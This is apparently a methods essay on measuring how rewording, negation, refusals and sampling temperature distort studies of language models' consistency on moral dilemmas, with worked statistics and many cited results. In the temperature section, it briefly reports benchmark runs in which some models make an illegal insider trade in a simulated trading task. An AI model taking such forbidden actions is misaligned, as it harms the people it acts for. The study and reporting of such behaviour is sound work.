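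The scenarios are an imperfect test. In a few of them, at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the action that annotators had rejected, such as exaggerating a fall to win a free throw in basketball, so a competent model may score below 100%. The scenarios have also been public since 2023, and newer models may have seen them in training. They average only 15 words before the two actions, compared with 36 for the ambiguous scenarios in the same survey, so a small model could pass this test and still fail to follow a longer dilemma. Newly written clear cases that match the dilemmas in length and answer format would make a better check.

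### Small models and the word "not"

Elkins and Chun's study shows how much small models can distort a framing experiment. The robbery case is one of 14 dilemmas, two from each of seven fields, including medicine, law and the military. Each of the 16 models saw every dilemma in four framings and answered 30 times per framing, for 26,880 responses in total. In the first framing, the proposal is that the repairman should rob the store, and in the second, that he should not. In the third, it is that he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store, and in the fourth, that he should not save her if it means he must rob it. The third and fourth framings add a goal and a condition, so only the first two isolate the effect of "not".

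The table shows the percentage of responses that counted as approval of the action, averaged over all 14 dilemmas.

| Framing | Small open models (4) | US commercial (8) | Chinese commercial (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should do it | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Should not do it | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | 100% | 57% | 44% |

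Under simple negation, approval by the small models rose from 24% to 77%. Disagreeing with "should not" counts as approval, so the models agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and about 23% of the "should not" proposals. This suggests that approval rose because they rejected most proposals of either kind, not because their moral views changed.

Elkins and Chun propose a signed test for this pattern. Let *p*₀ be the rate of agreement with "should" and *p*₁ the rate of agreement with "should not". A coherent model that always takes a side agrees with exactly one of the two, so the score *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 should be zero. The score is negative if the model tends to reject both proposals and positive if it tends to accept both. The small models scored −0.54, the US commercial models −0.08 and the Chinese ones +0.16. A model that ignores "not" agrees with both proposals at the same rate *p*,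 so its score is 2*p* − 1. If *p* is 23%, the score is −0.54, the same as the small models'.

The signed test doesn't detect random answering. A model that agrees at random with half of all proposals scores zero, as a coherent model does. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel when averaged over dilemmas. For both reasons, it helps to apply the test to clear cases as well, where a competent model should agree with nearly all of the right proposals and almost none of the wrong ones.

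The small models did not fail on every dilemma. In one, a soldier receives an order to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models approved of firing in 100% of responses under both "should" and "should not". Elkins and Chun take this as a sign that the models ignored the negation. But if the figures are on the same recoded scale as the others, a coherent model would also show equal approval under both wordings.

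Some responses also gave reasoning that contradicted their decision. The models had to answer "agree" or "disagree" first and then write a paragraph of reasoning. In the sample of 198 responses that human annotators read, the reasoning contradicted the recorded decision in 26 (13%). The four small models produced 21 of these conflicts, which was 32% of their responses in the sample, compared with 4.5% for the US models and 3% for the Chinese ones.

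The same annotators found that the agree/disagree measure overcounts approval, and its error was largest for the small models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the measure's agreement with the human labels was 0.90 for the Chinese models, 0.74 for the US models and 0.25 for the small ones. Under the negated framings, the annotators found genuine approval in 32% to 36% of responses in all three groups, so much of the difference between small and large models in the table above comes from the measure. An error that is largest for the smallest models is especially harmful in a scaling study because it distorts the measured effect of scale.

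GPT-4o-mini was tested as a judge to automate the human check. It labelled 81% of the responses correctly, but never used the categories for undecided answers and refusals.

These findings further weaken the modest, confounded correlation between size and sensitivity. Elkins and Chun measured a model's sensitivity as the gap between its highest and lowest approval rates across the four framings. The four small models were among the five most sensitive, so they could produce much of the correlation on their own. The ranking doesn't otherwise follow size closely. Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.71) was more sensitive than Granite 3.3 with 2 billion parameters (0.64), and Qwen3-8B (0.34) was about level with GPT-5.2 (0.37). Sensitivity rose in the check at temperature zero, but that check included none of the four small models.

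### Correcting agreement for chance

Since chance agreement depends on the number of options, researchers often rescale their results. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether models judge their own outputs by the same concepts they used to produce them. They scored each test as

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

so that 0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement and negative values are worse than chance. A model that gives the same verdict on 60% of cases scores 0.2 if there are two options and 0.5 if there are five.

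This correction assumes that a guessing model would choose all options equally often. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two raters, instead calculates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs. The two raters here are the same model under two wordings. If a model answers yes to 95% of cases under both wordings, random answers with those frequencies would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of cases.

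Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through an example in which both answers are yes in 90 of 100 cases and differ in the other 10. Agreement is 90%, but kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. A model with this pattern of answers would therefore be rated slightly less consistent than chance.

A low kappa is informative even when raw agreement is high, a combination statisticians call a paradox. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, found 95.1% agreement where chance alone would give 93.0%, for a kappa of 0.29. The paper argues that both figures are correct and that kappa is the less misleading guide to the strength of the agreement. A model that habitually says yes regardless of the case would produce high agreement, but so would a competent model given cases in which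 nearly every action is acceptable. Neither kappa nor raw agreement can distinguish between the two.

Two common alternatives are less sensitive to lopsided answers. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is (2 × agreement) − 1, which is the same as Mancoridis and Hitzig's correction when there are two options. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate shrinks as answers become more lopsided. The choice of statistic can determine the direction of a trend. In the next table, a small model answers yes to 95% of cases and a large one to 50%, and each is consistent with itself on 90% of cases.

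| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Consistency rises steeply with size when measured by kappa, falls slightly when measured by AC1, and stays the same on the other two measures. The models differ only in how often they say yes.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* suggests that kappa becomes unreliable once one answer accounts for more than about 60% of cases, and recommends AC1 instead. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI judges, omits kappa for this reason and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) also prefer raw agreement, but they warn that a model that gives every question the same label would score highly on it, so they report it with a measure of accuracy.

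A scaling study can do the same by reporting the flip rate on dilemmas alongside accuracy on clear cases. It should also report how often each model says yes under each wording. Choosing dilemmas that divide models fairly evenly between yes and no reduces the problem, although a set balanced for one model may be unbalanced for another.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer, or they reply in a form that the researcher's software cannot read. Most studies drop these responses, which is harmless only if they are rare or unrelated to model size and question wording.

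Suppose every model flips 5% of the time on a study's 60 easy dilemmas and 40% of the time on its 40 hard ones. A small model that answers all 100 has a flip rate of 19%. A large model that refuses 30 of the hard dilemmas has a flip rate of 10% on the remaining 70. The large model's flip rate is about half the small model's, even though the two flip equally often on the dilemmas they both answer.

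Refusals also depend on wording. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) re-examined a claim that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The original study used the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley towards fewer people. Its prompt named the problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" When Himmelreich gave GPT-4o this prompt 100 times, 14% of the responses were yes and 69% were refusals or gave no clear answer. The share of yes responses rose to 100% when the prompt described the scenario in full, and to 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible.

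The approval rate for the original prompt depends on how missing answers are treated. It is 14% if they count as "no" and about 45% if they are dropped, because the model said no in 17% of responses. Both figures are far below the near-unanimous approval under the other wordings. Himmelreich attributes the missing answers to safety refusals triggered by a request for advice. This may be only part of the explanation, since adding a description of the scenario was enough to remove them.

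The smaller GPT-4o-mini seemed much more consistent on the trolley problem, answering yes between 88% and 100% of the time under all four wordings. But it also said yes when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so it may have just had a habit of saying yes. A comparison of these two models on this problem would have found the smaller one more consistent, partly because of the larger one's refusals and partly because of the smaller one's bias toward the word "yes".

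In a related dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a person off a bridge. The reasoning model o3-mini refused to answer 86% of the time under the original wording but never refused when the prompt described the scenario, and its approval rose from 2% to 71%. Himmelreich concludes that researchers must analyse non-answers rather than exclude them. Refusal rates may also change over time. GPT-4o's share of yes answers to the original prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although the model version did not change.

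Replacing missing answers with a neutral value creates other errors. When a model gave no valid answer under a wording, Scherrer and colleagues set the probability of each action to 0.5. If this happens under all six wordings, the model gets a perfect consistency score. If it happens under two, and the model always chooses the same action under the other four, its score drops from 1 to 0.68 although its preference never changed. Most models in the survey gave invalid answers about 1% of the time or less, but smaller models gave them more often.

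Some studies press the model for an answer. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* followed refusals with a standard request to choose one of the options. Scherrer and colleagues told models in advance not to begin with phrases such as "I cannot". These methods recover answers, but an answer given under pressure may differ from one given freely, so every model should get the same instructions. Researchers should also read apparent refusals, because some are failures to understand the task rather than refusals on moral grounds. Scherrer and colleagues noticed that small models often copied "I cannot" from the instructions and followed it with random text.

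Large models can also give unreadable answers. Elkins and Chun's software rejected any response with a missing or invalid field. In an extended set of 27 models, Gemini 3 Pro gave usable answers on only one of the 14 dilemmas, so Elkins and Chun excluded it under a rule requiring 80% compliance.

Researchers can compare models only on cases that all of them answer. Two of Huang's 20 dilemmas, both about veterinary medicine, triggered refusals from some providers' models, so the main analysis used the other 18 for every model. But the shared cases may be the easy ones. Researchers can also calculate limits on the flip rate by counting every missing pair first as consistent and then as a flip. For the large model in the example above, the limits are 7% and 37%. The small model's 19% falls between them, so the data would not show that the models differ.

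### A rule for excluding or flagging models

Researchers should decide which models to exclude before they see the flip rates. Removing models because they flip often would select on the outcome under study and could flatten a real trend. The following rule uses separate evidence of competence and applies to models of every size. Its thresholds are conventions, so researchers should fix them in advance and check whether other reasonable values change the result.

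1. Give every model at least 200 clear cases in the same answer format and wordings as the dilemmas. Balance the order of the options, and make "yes" the right answer in half the cases.
2. Retest a model in another format if its accuracy is below 75% under any wording, or if it gives usable answers to fewer than 80% of the questions. Free text is a good choice. In Huang's experiments, 97.5% of free-text responses clearly committed to one course of action.
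3. Exclude the model from the main trend if it fails again. If it passes only in the new format, use that format for all the models, because a change of format partway along the size range would be another confound.
4. Flag a model that passes with an accuracy below 90%, or whose *p*₀ + *p*₁ − 1 on clear cases is further than 0.2 from zero. Flag it too if it refuses much more often under one wording than another.
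5. Fit the trend with and without the flagged models, and publish the results of the excluded ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig handle individual test items in a similar way, leaving invalid ones out of the scores but keeping them in the logs.

If the slope depends on the flagged models, the study has probably measured how well models follow the question. Excluding those models also narrows the claim. If every model below 3 billion parameters fails, for example, the remaining data can support a trend only above that size.

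## Setting temperature and measuring repeat-sampling noise

Even when a model understands every question, its verdict may change between two wordings either because the wording affected it or because the answer was sampled again from the same probabilities. Asking each wording several times lets a researcher estimate how much disagreement comes from each cause.

### Subtracting disagreement within a wording

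Start from the expected flip rate for one case, *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*), where *p* and *q* are the probabilities of a yes under wordings A and B. Two answers to the same wording differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for A and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for B. The average of these last two is the noise floor, or how often the model disagrees with itself when nothing has changed:

*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)

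Subtracting the noise floor from the disagreement between wordings leaves

*p*² − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*p* − *q*)²

The excess of disagreement between wordings over disagreement within a wording is zero whenever the wording has no effect, however much the model's answers vary between samples. Suppose the model gives a particular answer with probability *p* = 0.75 under one wording and *q* = 0.55 under another. Answers to different wordings disagree 47.5% of the time, and answers to the same wording disagree 43.5% of the time on average, so the excess is 4 points. Repeat-sampling noise accounts for more than nine-tenths of the raw flip rate.

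Because the excess is a squared quantity, a shift of 20 percentage points in the probability of yes produces an excess of only 4 percentage points. Averaging the excess over all cases and then taking the square root returns it to the scale of probabilities. The result ignores direction, so the shifts don't cancel out if a framing raises approval in half the cases and lowers it in the other half. With more than two possible verdicts, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each verdict.

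To estimate how much more answers differ between wordings A and B than within the same wording, a researcher compares every answer to A with every answer to B, and every answer with the other answers to the same wording. The estimate for a single case is sometimes negative by chance, but negative values have to stay in the average because replacing them with zero would make noise look like a framing effect.

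Two answers per wording are enough in principle to estimate the excess, but the estimate is imprecise. If a model is evenly split on each of 100 cases and wording has no effect, the estimated excess has a standard error of about 4.3 points with two answers per wording and 0.7 points with ten. With only two answers per wording, a study would probably miss the 4-point excess in the example.

Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) apply the same idea to five paraphrases at once in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine models three simulated jobs, including one in which a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak but is told to wait for legal review before intervening. They ran each paraphrase 100 times at a temperature of 0.7, then took the variance of the intervention rate across paraphrases and subtracted the variance that repeat sampling alone would cause. The average of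 (*p* − *q*)² over all pairs of paraphrases is twice this corrected variance, so the two methods measure the same thing.

With 100 runs, sampling noise gives each rate a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. In eight of the nine models, the rates for at least one pair of paraphrases of the same scenario differed by more than 50 points, and the largest gap was 99 points. Sampling noise cannot explain gaps that large. The usual error bar around a single wording reflects only this noise, so it can badly understate how uncertain the model's verdict is.

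Elkins and Chun measured sensitivity as a gap between approval rates. Chance alone can produce a gap, so they simulated the gap expected with no framing effect and subtracted it. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 both scored 0.18 before the correction. Afterward, Gemini scored 0.07 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.16, both with wide margins of error. The correction is probably too large for models with strong framing effects, because chance adds less to a gap that is already wide.

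### Noise and rewording in 2,939 personal conflicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used the same Reddit conflicts to measure repeat-sampling noise and the effects of several kinds of rewording. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the edited versions. Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one. Point-of-view edits retold the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's conventions. Four other models, run at a temperature of 0.4, then chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information.

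They also varied the protocol, meaning how the model receives its instructions and gives its answer. In one version, the model explained itself before giving a verdict. Another put the instructions in the system prompt, a separate message where developers normally set a model's task. A third gave no instructions, and another model classified the free-form reply.

| Model | Surface edits | Point of view | Noise floor | Explanation first | System prompt | No instructions |
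|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measure the flip rate and the noise floor on different scales, but conclude that surface edits behave like noise because the 7.5% flip rate lies within the 4% to 13% range of the noise floors. The noise floor is the share of conflicts on which three runs of the unedited text did not all agree. The flip rate is how often one answer to the edited text differs from the majority verdict of those three runs. Even a model with no sensitivity to wording gets different scores on the two measures, as this table shows for yes/no answers.

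| Comparison | Yes with probability 0.95 | Yes with probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement among three runs | 14.25% | 75% |
| Disagreement between two runs | 9.5% | 50% |
| One run against the majority verdict | 5% | 50% |

The last row assumes that the researcher knows the true majority verdict. If it comes from only three runs, the 5% becomes 5.7%.

For yes/no answers, redraws should therefore produce a flip rate between one-third and two-thirds of the three-run noise floor. The fraction is close to one-third if the model is nearly certain in most cases, and close to two-thirds if a few evenly split cases cause most of the disagreement. With five verdicts, the upper limit is somewhat higher. By this estimate, redraws would account for roughly 3 to 6 points of the 7.5%, so surface edits probably have a small effect.

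The conversion matters more for comparing models. The raw flip rates under surface edits are almost equal, with DeepSeek's slightly the highest. Redraws alone would make DeepSeek flip on about 4% to 9% of conflicts, which could account for its entire 8.2% rate. They would make GPT-4.1 flip on only 1% to 3%, leaving at least 4 of its 7.3 percentage points unexplained. Surface edits may therefore affect GPT-4.1 the most, even though its answers vary the least when the same prompt is repeated.

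Uncertain cases pose a similar problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled 15 answers to each of 200 conflicts and found that edits flipped a model's verdict more often where its answers had varied more. They measured variation by entropy, rescaled so that 1 means an even spread over all five verdicts. The predicted flip rate was 15% to 25% at an entropy of 0.05 and 35% to 55% at 0.4. They infer that edits tip ambiguous cases one way or the other.

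If the model's answers are split between two verdicts, an entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, and two answers will disagree 46% of the time even without an edit. At an entropy of 0.05, the split is about 98.5 to 1.5, and two answers will disagree only 3% of the time. Repeat sampling could therefore explain nearly all the flips in the uncertain conflicts but few of those in the settled ones.

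The point-of-view effect is too large to be noise under any of these conversions. Its cause is less clear, because the retold versions also came with differently worded instructions and answer labels, which may account for some of the 24.3%. Persuasive cues, such as a sentence saying that the narrator's friends agree with them, flipped 10.8% of verdicts, but they add information that could legitimately affect the verdict.

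The ranking of the models also depends on the protocol. GPT-4.1 had the lowest noise floor and the lowest point-of-view rate, yet it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system prompt, while Claude changed 11%. Each rate is based on 100 conflicts, but a 28-point difference is far larger than chance would explain. Two scaling studies that used different protocols could therefore rank the same models differently.

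The protocol rates are not directly comparable with the 7.5% and 24.3%. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose the 100 conflicts so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable, so the balanced sample would show more flips under any manipulation. The 55% for free-form replies also includes classification errors, since the model that classified the replies agreed with each of two human annotators on only about half of them.

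### What temperature does to a framing effect

For a yes/no answer, a temperature of *T* turns a probability *p* into

*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> / (*p*<sup>1/*T*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>1/*T*</sup>)

This is the same as dividing the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by *T*. Lowering the temperature therefore narrows the transition width, Huang's measure of how gradually answers shift from no to yes as a model's moral stance changes.

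Subtracting the noise floor removes the effect of repeat sampling, but the remainder still depends on temperature. The next table recalculates the earlier example, which had probabilities of 0.75 and 0.55 at a temperature of 1, for other temperatures.

| Temperature | Yes under A | Yes under B | Between wordings | Within a wording | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 49.3% | 48.1% | 1.2 points |
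| 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 47.5% | 43.5% | 4.0 points |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 42.1% | 33.0% | 9.1 points |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 31.4% | 22.6% | 8.8 points |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 11.9% | 10.4% | 1.4 points |
| Greedy | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

As the temperature falls, the excess more than doubles, then disappears because both wordings favour yes. If wording B had started at 0.45 instead of 0.55, the excess would have climbed towards 100 points. Lowering the temperature can therefore hide or magnify a framing effect, which may be one reason negation sensitivity rose at temperature zero in Elkins and Chun's experiment.

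*SaGE* asked models 500 moral questions five times in the same words and then in five paraphrases, at several temperatures. As the temperature rose, repeated answers became less alike, while the similarity of answers to paraphrases barely changed. The paper concludes that consistency is intrinsic to a model and not a function of temperature. But the effect of paraphrasing is the gap between the two similarity scores, and that gap shrank as the temperature rose. The test also scored free text from models released in 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about verdicts from current models.

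### Why one setting does not equalise models

Giving every model the same temperature does not remove temperature as a confound, because it acts on probabilities that already differ. At a temperature of 1, the earlier pair of models that wording does not affect have probabilities of yes of 0.7 and 0.95, and the ratio between their flip rates is about 4 to 1. At 0.5 the rates are 26% and 0.6%, a ratio of nearly 50 to 1, and at 2 they are 48% and 30%. A study could report almost any ratio between these models by changing only their shared temperature.

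In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured repeat-sampling noise in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, though not on moral dilemmas. The models repeatedly judged which of two responses to a task was better. Most of the 29 tasks were in areas such as coding, writing and mathematics, and only two concerned ethics. The flip rate here is the share of repeated judgments that differed from the most common one.

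| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

The two judges look equally reliable at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 one flips almost three times as often as the other. The exact figures call for some caution because Yagubyan ran 50 trials per task at temperature 1 but only 10 at temperature 0, and fewer trials bias this kind of flip rate downward. A judge evenly split between two responses would average a flip rate of about 44% with 50 trials and 38% with 10. The bias is the same for both judges, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

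Post-training may affect how sensitive a model is to temperature. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested three models on arithmetic problems at settings from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1. Accuracy fell from 5.8% to 3.8% in a base model and stayed within a percentage point of its starting level in two instruction-tuned models. The models also differed in size, developer and architecture, so post-training is only one possible explanation. Stable accuracy is also weak evidence of consistent answers, because a model can get the same number of problems right in each run but not the same ones.

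Default temperatures differ between models, so leaving every model on its default doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's default in Yagubyan's experiment was 1, while the configuration file supplied with Meta's Llama 3 assistants sets 0.6. If a model answers yes with probability 0.7 at a temperature of 1, two of its answers to the same question would differ 42% of the time under the first default and 32% under the second.

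Meta's file also sets top-p to 0.9, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of them to reach a total probability of at least 0.9. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 will then always answer "yes", and its disagreement with itself drops from 9.5% to zero. Studies that report temperature but not top-p therefore leave out a setting that can remove the noise.

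Some models do not let users choose a temperature. OpenAI's o3-mini did not, and neither did Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its extended thinking was on. A researcher can still measure the noise floor of such a model by repeating each question, but only at the setting the developer has fixed. Running the other models at the same nominal temperature would not make them comparable to it.

### Greedy decoding and the noise that remains

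Greedy decoding should eliminate changes in answers between repeated samples. This makes some measures meaningless. Costa and colleagues' robustness score, for example, rises without limit as temperature approaches zero. Like greedy decoding, a majority vote over sampled answers hides the strength of a preference, and it also takes a lot of compute. Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time, and on the less stable half of the tasks even 50 runs were not always enough.

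Hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A commercial service processes many users' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the arithmetic. The differences are tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens are almost equally likely.

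*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that the two highest-scoring tokens were exactly tied at a median of 1.16% of greedy decoding steps, in 19 open models working on ordinary text. These ties occur because the 16-bit number format stores scores in increments of 0.0625 or more. Even the smallest increment separates probabilities of about 0.516 and 0.484, so rounding can turn a weaker preference into a tie. At the median rate, a 200-token answer would contain about two exact ties, and one different token early in an explanation can lead to a different verdict at the end.

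Libert and colleagues' temperature test shows how much answers can still vary at temperature zero. They put seven models in a scenario where a trading agent can act on an insider tip, and ran it 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1. If decoding were deterministic, 300 runs of one prompt would produce the illegal trade either every time or never. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1 made the trade in 5.3% of runs and Qwen3 235B in 1.7%. Mistral Small 3.2 made it in 59% to 76% of runs at every temperature tested, including zero. Unless the prompts varied between runs, something other than temperature was producing different answers.

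Yagubyan writes that the hosting service probably caused the flips that remained at temperature zero. But the study also randomised the order of the two responses between trials, which could also explain the flips. A deterministic judge that always prefers the first response would flip on about half its trials, and GPT-4.1-mini's flip rate did reach 50% on one task at temperature zero. Measuring repeat noise alone requires keeping the prompt identical, including the order of the options.

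Hosted models' answers can also drift over days, as GPT-4o's did on the trolley problem in Himmelreich's study. If all the answers to wording A come from Monday and all those to wording B from the following week, drift will look like a framing effect. Sending requests for both wordings in random order over the same period spreads any drift evenly between them.

### When the model reasons before answering

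Temperature applies to every token, so a model that writes out its reasoning makes hundreds of draws before it reaches a verdict. Suppose the reasoning leads towards approval in 70% of runs and towards disapproval in the rest, and the model then gives the matching verdict with probability 0.99. Two complete runs will disagree 42% of the time. If the researcher saves one piece of reasoning and redraws only the final word, the answers will disagree 2% of the time, because the saved reasoning already largely determines the verdict.

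The noise-floor calculation still works for such models, as long as *p* and *q* refer to complete runs and each repeat includes new reasoning. The temperature formula no longer applies, because it describes a single yes/no token, for which raising the temperature can only move the probability towards one half. In Libert and colleagues' test, where models wrote longer responses, DeepSeek's rate of illegal trades rose from 5.3% at temperature zero to 53.3% at 0.6 and then fell again. Three of the other models never made the trade at any temperature. A temperature change that barely affects one model can therefore alter both another model's typical verdict and how often that model departs from it.

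Reasoning does not guarantee steadier verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, which had an overall flip rate of 19.4%, compared with 12.4% for the original four models across all their text edits. The reasoning models were tested on the sample balanced by verdict, which contains more fragile cases, so the difference may not be due to reasoning. One of them, QwQ-32B, flipped on 26.9% of surface edits, while the other three ranged from 12.9% to 21.2%. Those figures combine the effects of editing the text and resampling the reasoning, which only repeated runs on identical text can separate.

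### Sweeping the temperature or reading the probabilities

The most widely applicable remedy is a temperature sweep. A researcher might collect ten answers to each wording at temperatures of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, with top-p set to 1 so that no answers are discarded. For 100 dilemmas in two wordings, this takes 6,000 requests per model. The researcher would then report the disagreement between wordings, the disagreement within them, and the excess of the first over the second at each temperature. If larger models have a smaller excess at all three temperatures, the choice of temperature did not create the trend. If the trend appears at only one, it depends on the temperature as well as on the models.

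A temperature sweep cannot include models with a fixed temperature, and it does not remove differences in sharpness, since a model with more extreme probabilities stays more extreme at every shared setting. If consistency does not change across the sweep, the result may be false, because some services accept a temperature value and then ignore it. Including a few prompts known to give varied answers at high temperatures will reveal this.

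If a provider reveals the probabilities of the first answer token, a researcher can read *p* and *q* directly and calculate the excess without sampling noise. The formula above also uses *p* and *q* to give the expected flip rate at every other temperature. Costa and colleagues used this method to draw temperature curves for five OpenAI models. They checked the curves for the smaller models against 50 samples per question at temperatures of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, and the two agreed well.

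The method has practical limits. OpenAI's service returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so Costa and colleagues gave any missing rating the lowest probability on the list, which slightly exaggerates the model's uncertainty. Different spellings of an answer, such as "Yes" and "yes", are separate tokens, so their probabilities have to be added. Hosting noise can shift the probabilities slightly between requests, so a few repeats are still worthwhile.

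Most importantly, the first token has to be the verdict. Asking for the verdict first makes the probabilities readable but measures the model's immediate answer, which may differ from the one it would reach after reasoning. If the model reasons first, the probability of the final word describes only the last step of one run, so the whole response has to be repeated to measure the noise.

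## Separating sharper answers from weaker framing effects

Repeating each question shows how much of a flip rate comes from resampling, but the remaining flips still depend on how sharp the model's answers are. A large model can flip less than a small one because its probabilities are more extreme, even though rewording the question moves both equally far. To distinguish sharper answers from weaker framing effects, a researcher needs to measure the effect of wording in a way that doesn't depend on sharpness.

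### A response curve for moral verdicts

Huang's study of yes/no bias provides such a measure. Take a case in two wordings, one that pushes the model towards yes and one that pushes it towards no. The probabilities of yes are

*p*₊ = σ((*θ* + *m*)/*s*) and *p*₋ = σ((*θ* − *m*)/*s*)

where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *x* is zero.

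- The stance *θ* is how strongly the model favours the action, from −1 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). Zero is a tie.
- The framing shift *m* is how far the wording moves the model along that scale. With *m* = 0.2, a model with a stance of 0.3 answers as if its stance were 0.5 under one wording and 0.1 under the other.
- The transition width *s* is how gradually answers change from no to yes. Moving the probability of yes from 10% to 90% takes a change in stance of about 4.4 times *s*. With *s* = 0.05 that is 0.22, while with *s* = 0.5 it is 2.2, more than the whole scale.

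The next table keeps *m* at 0.2 and narrows *s*. It gives the expected flip rate for one sampled answer to each wording.

| Transition width | Flip rate at stance 0.3 | Flip rate at stance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 88% |

At a stance of 0.3, the model leans towards yes under both wordings, so sharper answers agree more often. At 0.1, the less favourable wording pushes the model past the tie to −0.1, where it leans towards no, so sharper answers disagree more often. Sharpening can therefore either raise or lower the flip rate. In a study with only these two kinds of dilemma, narrowing *s* from 0.5 to 0.05 would lower the overall rate if fewer than about half of the dilemmas were at 0.1, and raise it otherwise.

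Subtracting the noise floor does not solve the problem. In the table below, *m* is again 0.2, but the dilemmas are spread evenly from −1 to 1.

| Transition width | Flip rate | Excess over noise floor | Average change in probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 2 points | 15 points |
| 0.1 | 21% | 11 points | 20 points |
| 0.05 | 20% | 15 points | 20 points |

A researcher who plotted the flip rate would conclude that sharper models resist rewording better, while one who plotted the excess would conclude that they resist it less well. The average change in probability is less sensitive to sharpness, because the average gap between two identical curves a fixed distance apart does not depend on their steepness, as long as the dilemmas cover the whole transition. It is a useful fallback when the wording pushes every dilemma in the same direction, since changes in opposite directions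 cancel.

With greedy decoding, *s* doesn't affect the flip rate of a model that answers without reasoning. The model flips exactly when its stance is within *m* of zero, so its flip rate is the share of dilemmas in that range. This share depends on the model's stances as well as on *m*. A large model with stronger stances on the chosen dilemmas will therefore flip less than a small one, even if wording moves both equally.

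### Measuring the stance separately

Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, which differed in how much reasoning they allowed. Huang sent 1.35 million requests, each in a separate session at a temperature of 1. The 20 dilemmas include sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. In each, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other keeps the rule.

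Huang measured stance without a yes/no question by asking each model to rate how acceptable each course of action was. The question had 24 versions, combining two number scales, three wordings, two scale directions and the two courses of action. The stance is the average rating of the rule-breaking course minus that of the alternative, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In every configuration, stances on the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis spanned at least two-thirds of the range from −1 to 1. Equivalent versions of the question typically gave stances that differed by about 0.14, so the measure is coherent but not exact.

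For the yes/no part, Huang used the approve and oppose questions, each with either "yes" or "no" printed first. Varying both features separates a pull towards a word from a pull towards a position. For each configuration, Huang found the values of *m* and *s* that brought the two curves closest to the observed answer rates, fitting the word and position effects separately. Huang calculated the margins of error by refitting to random resamples of the dilemmas.

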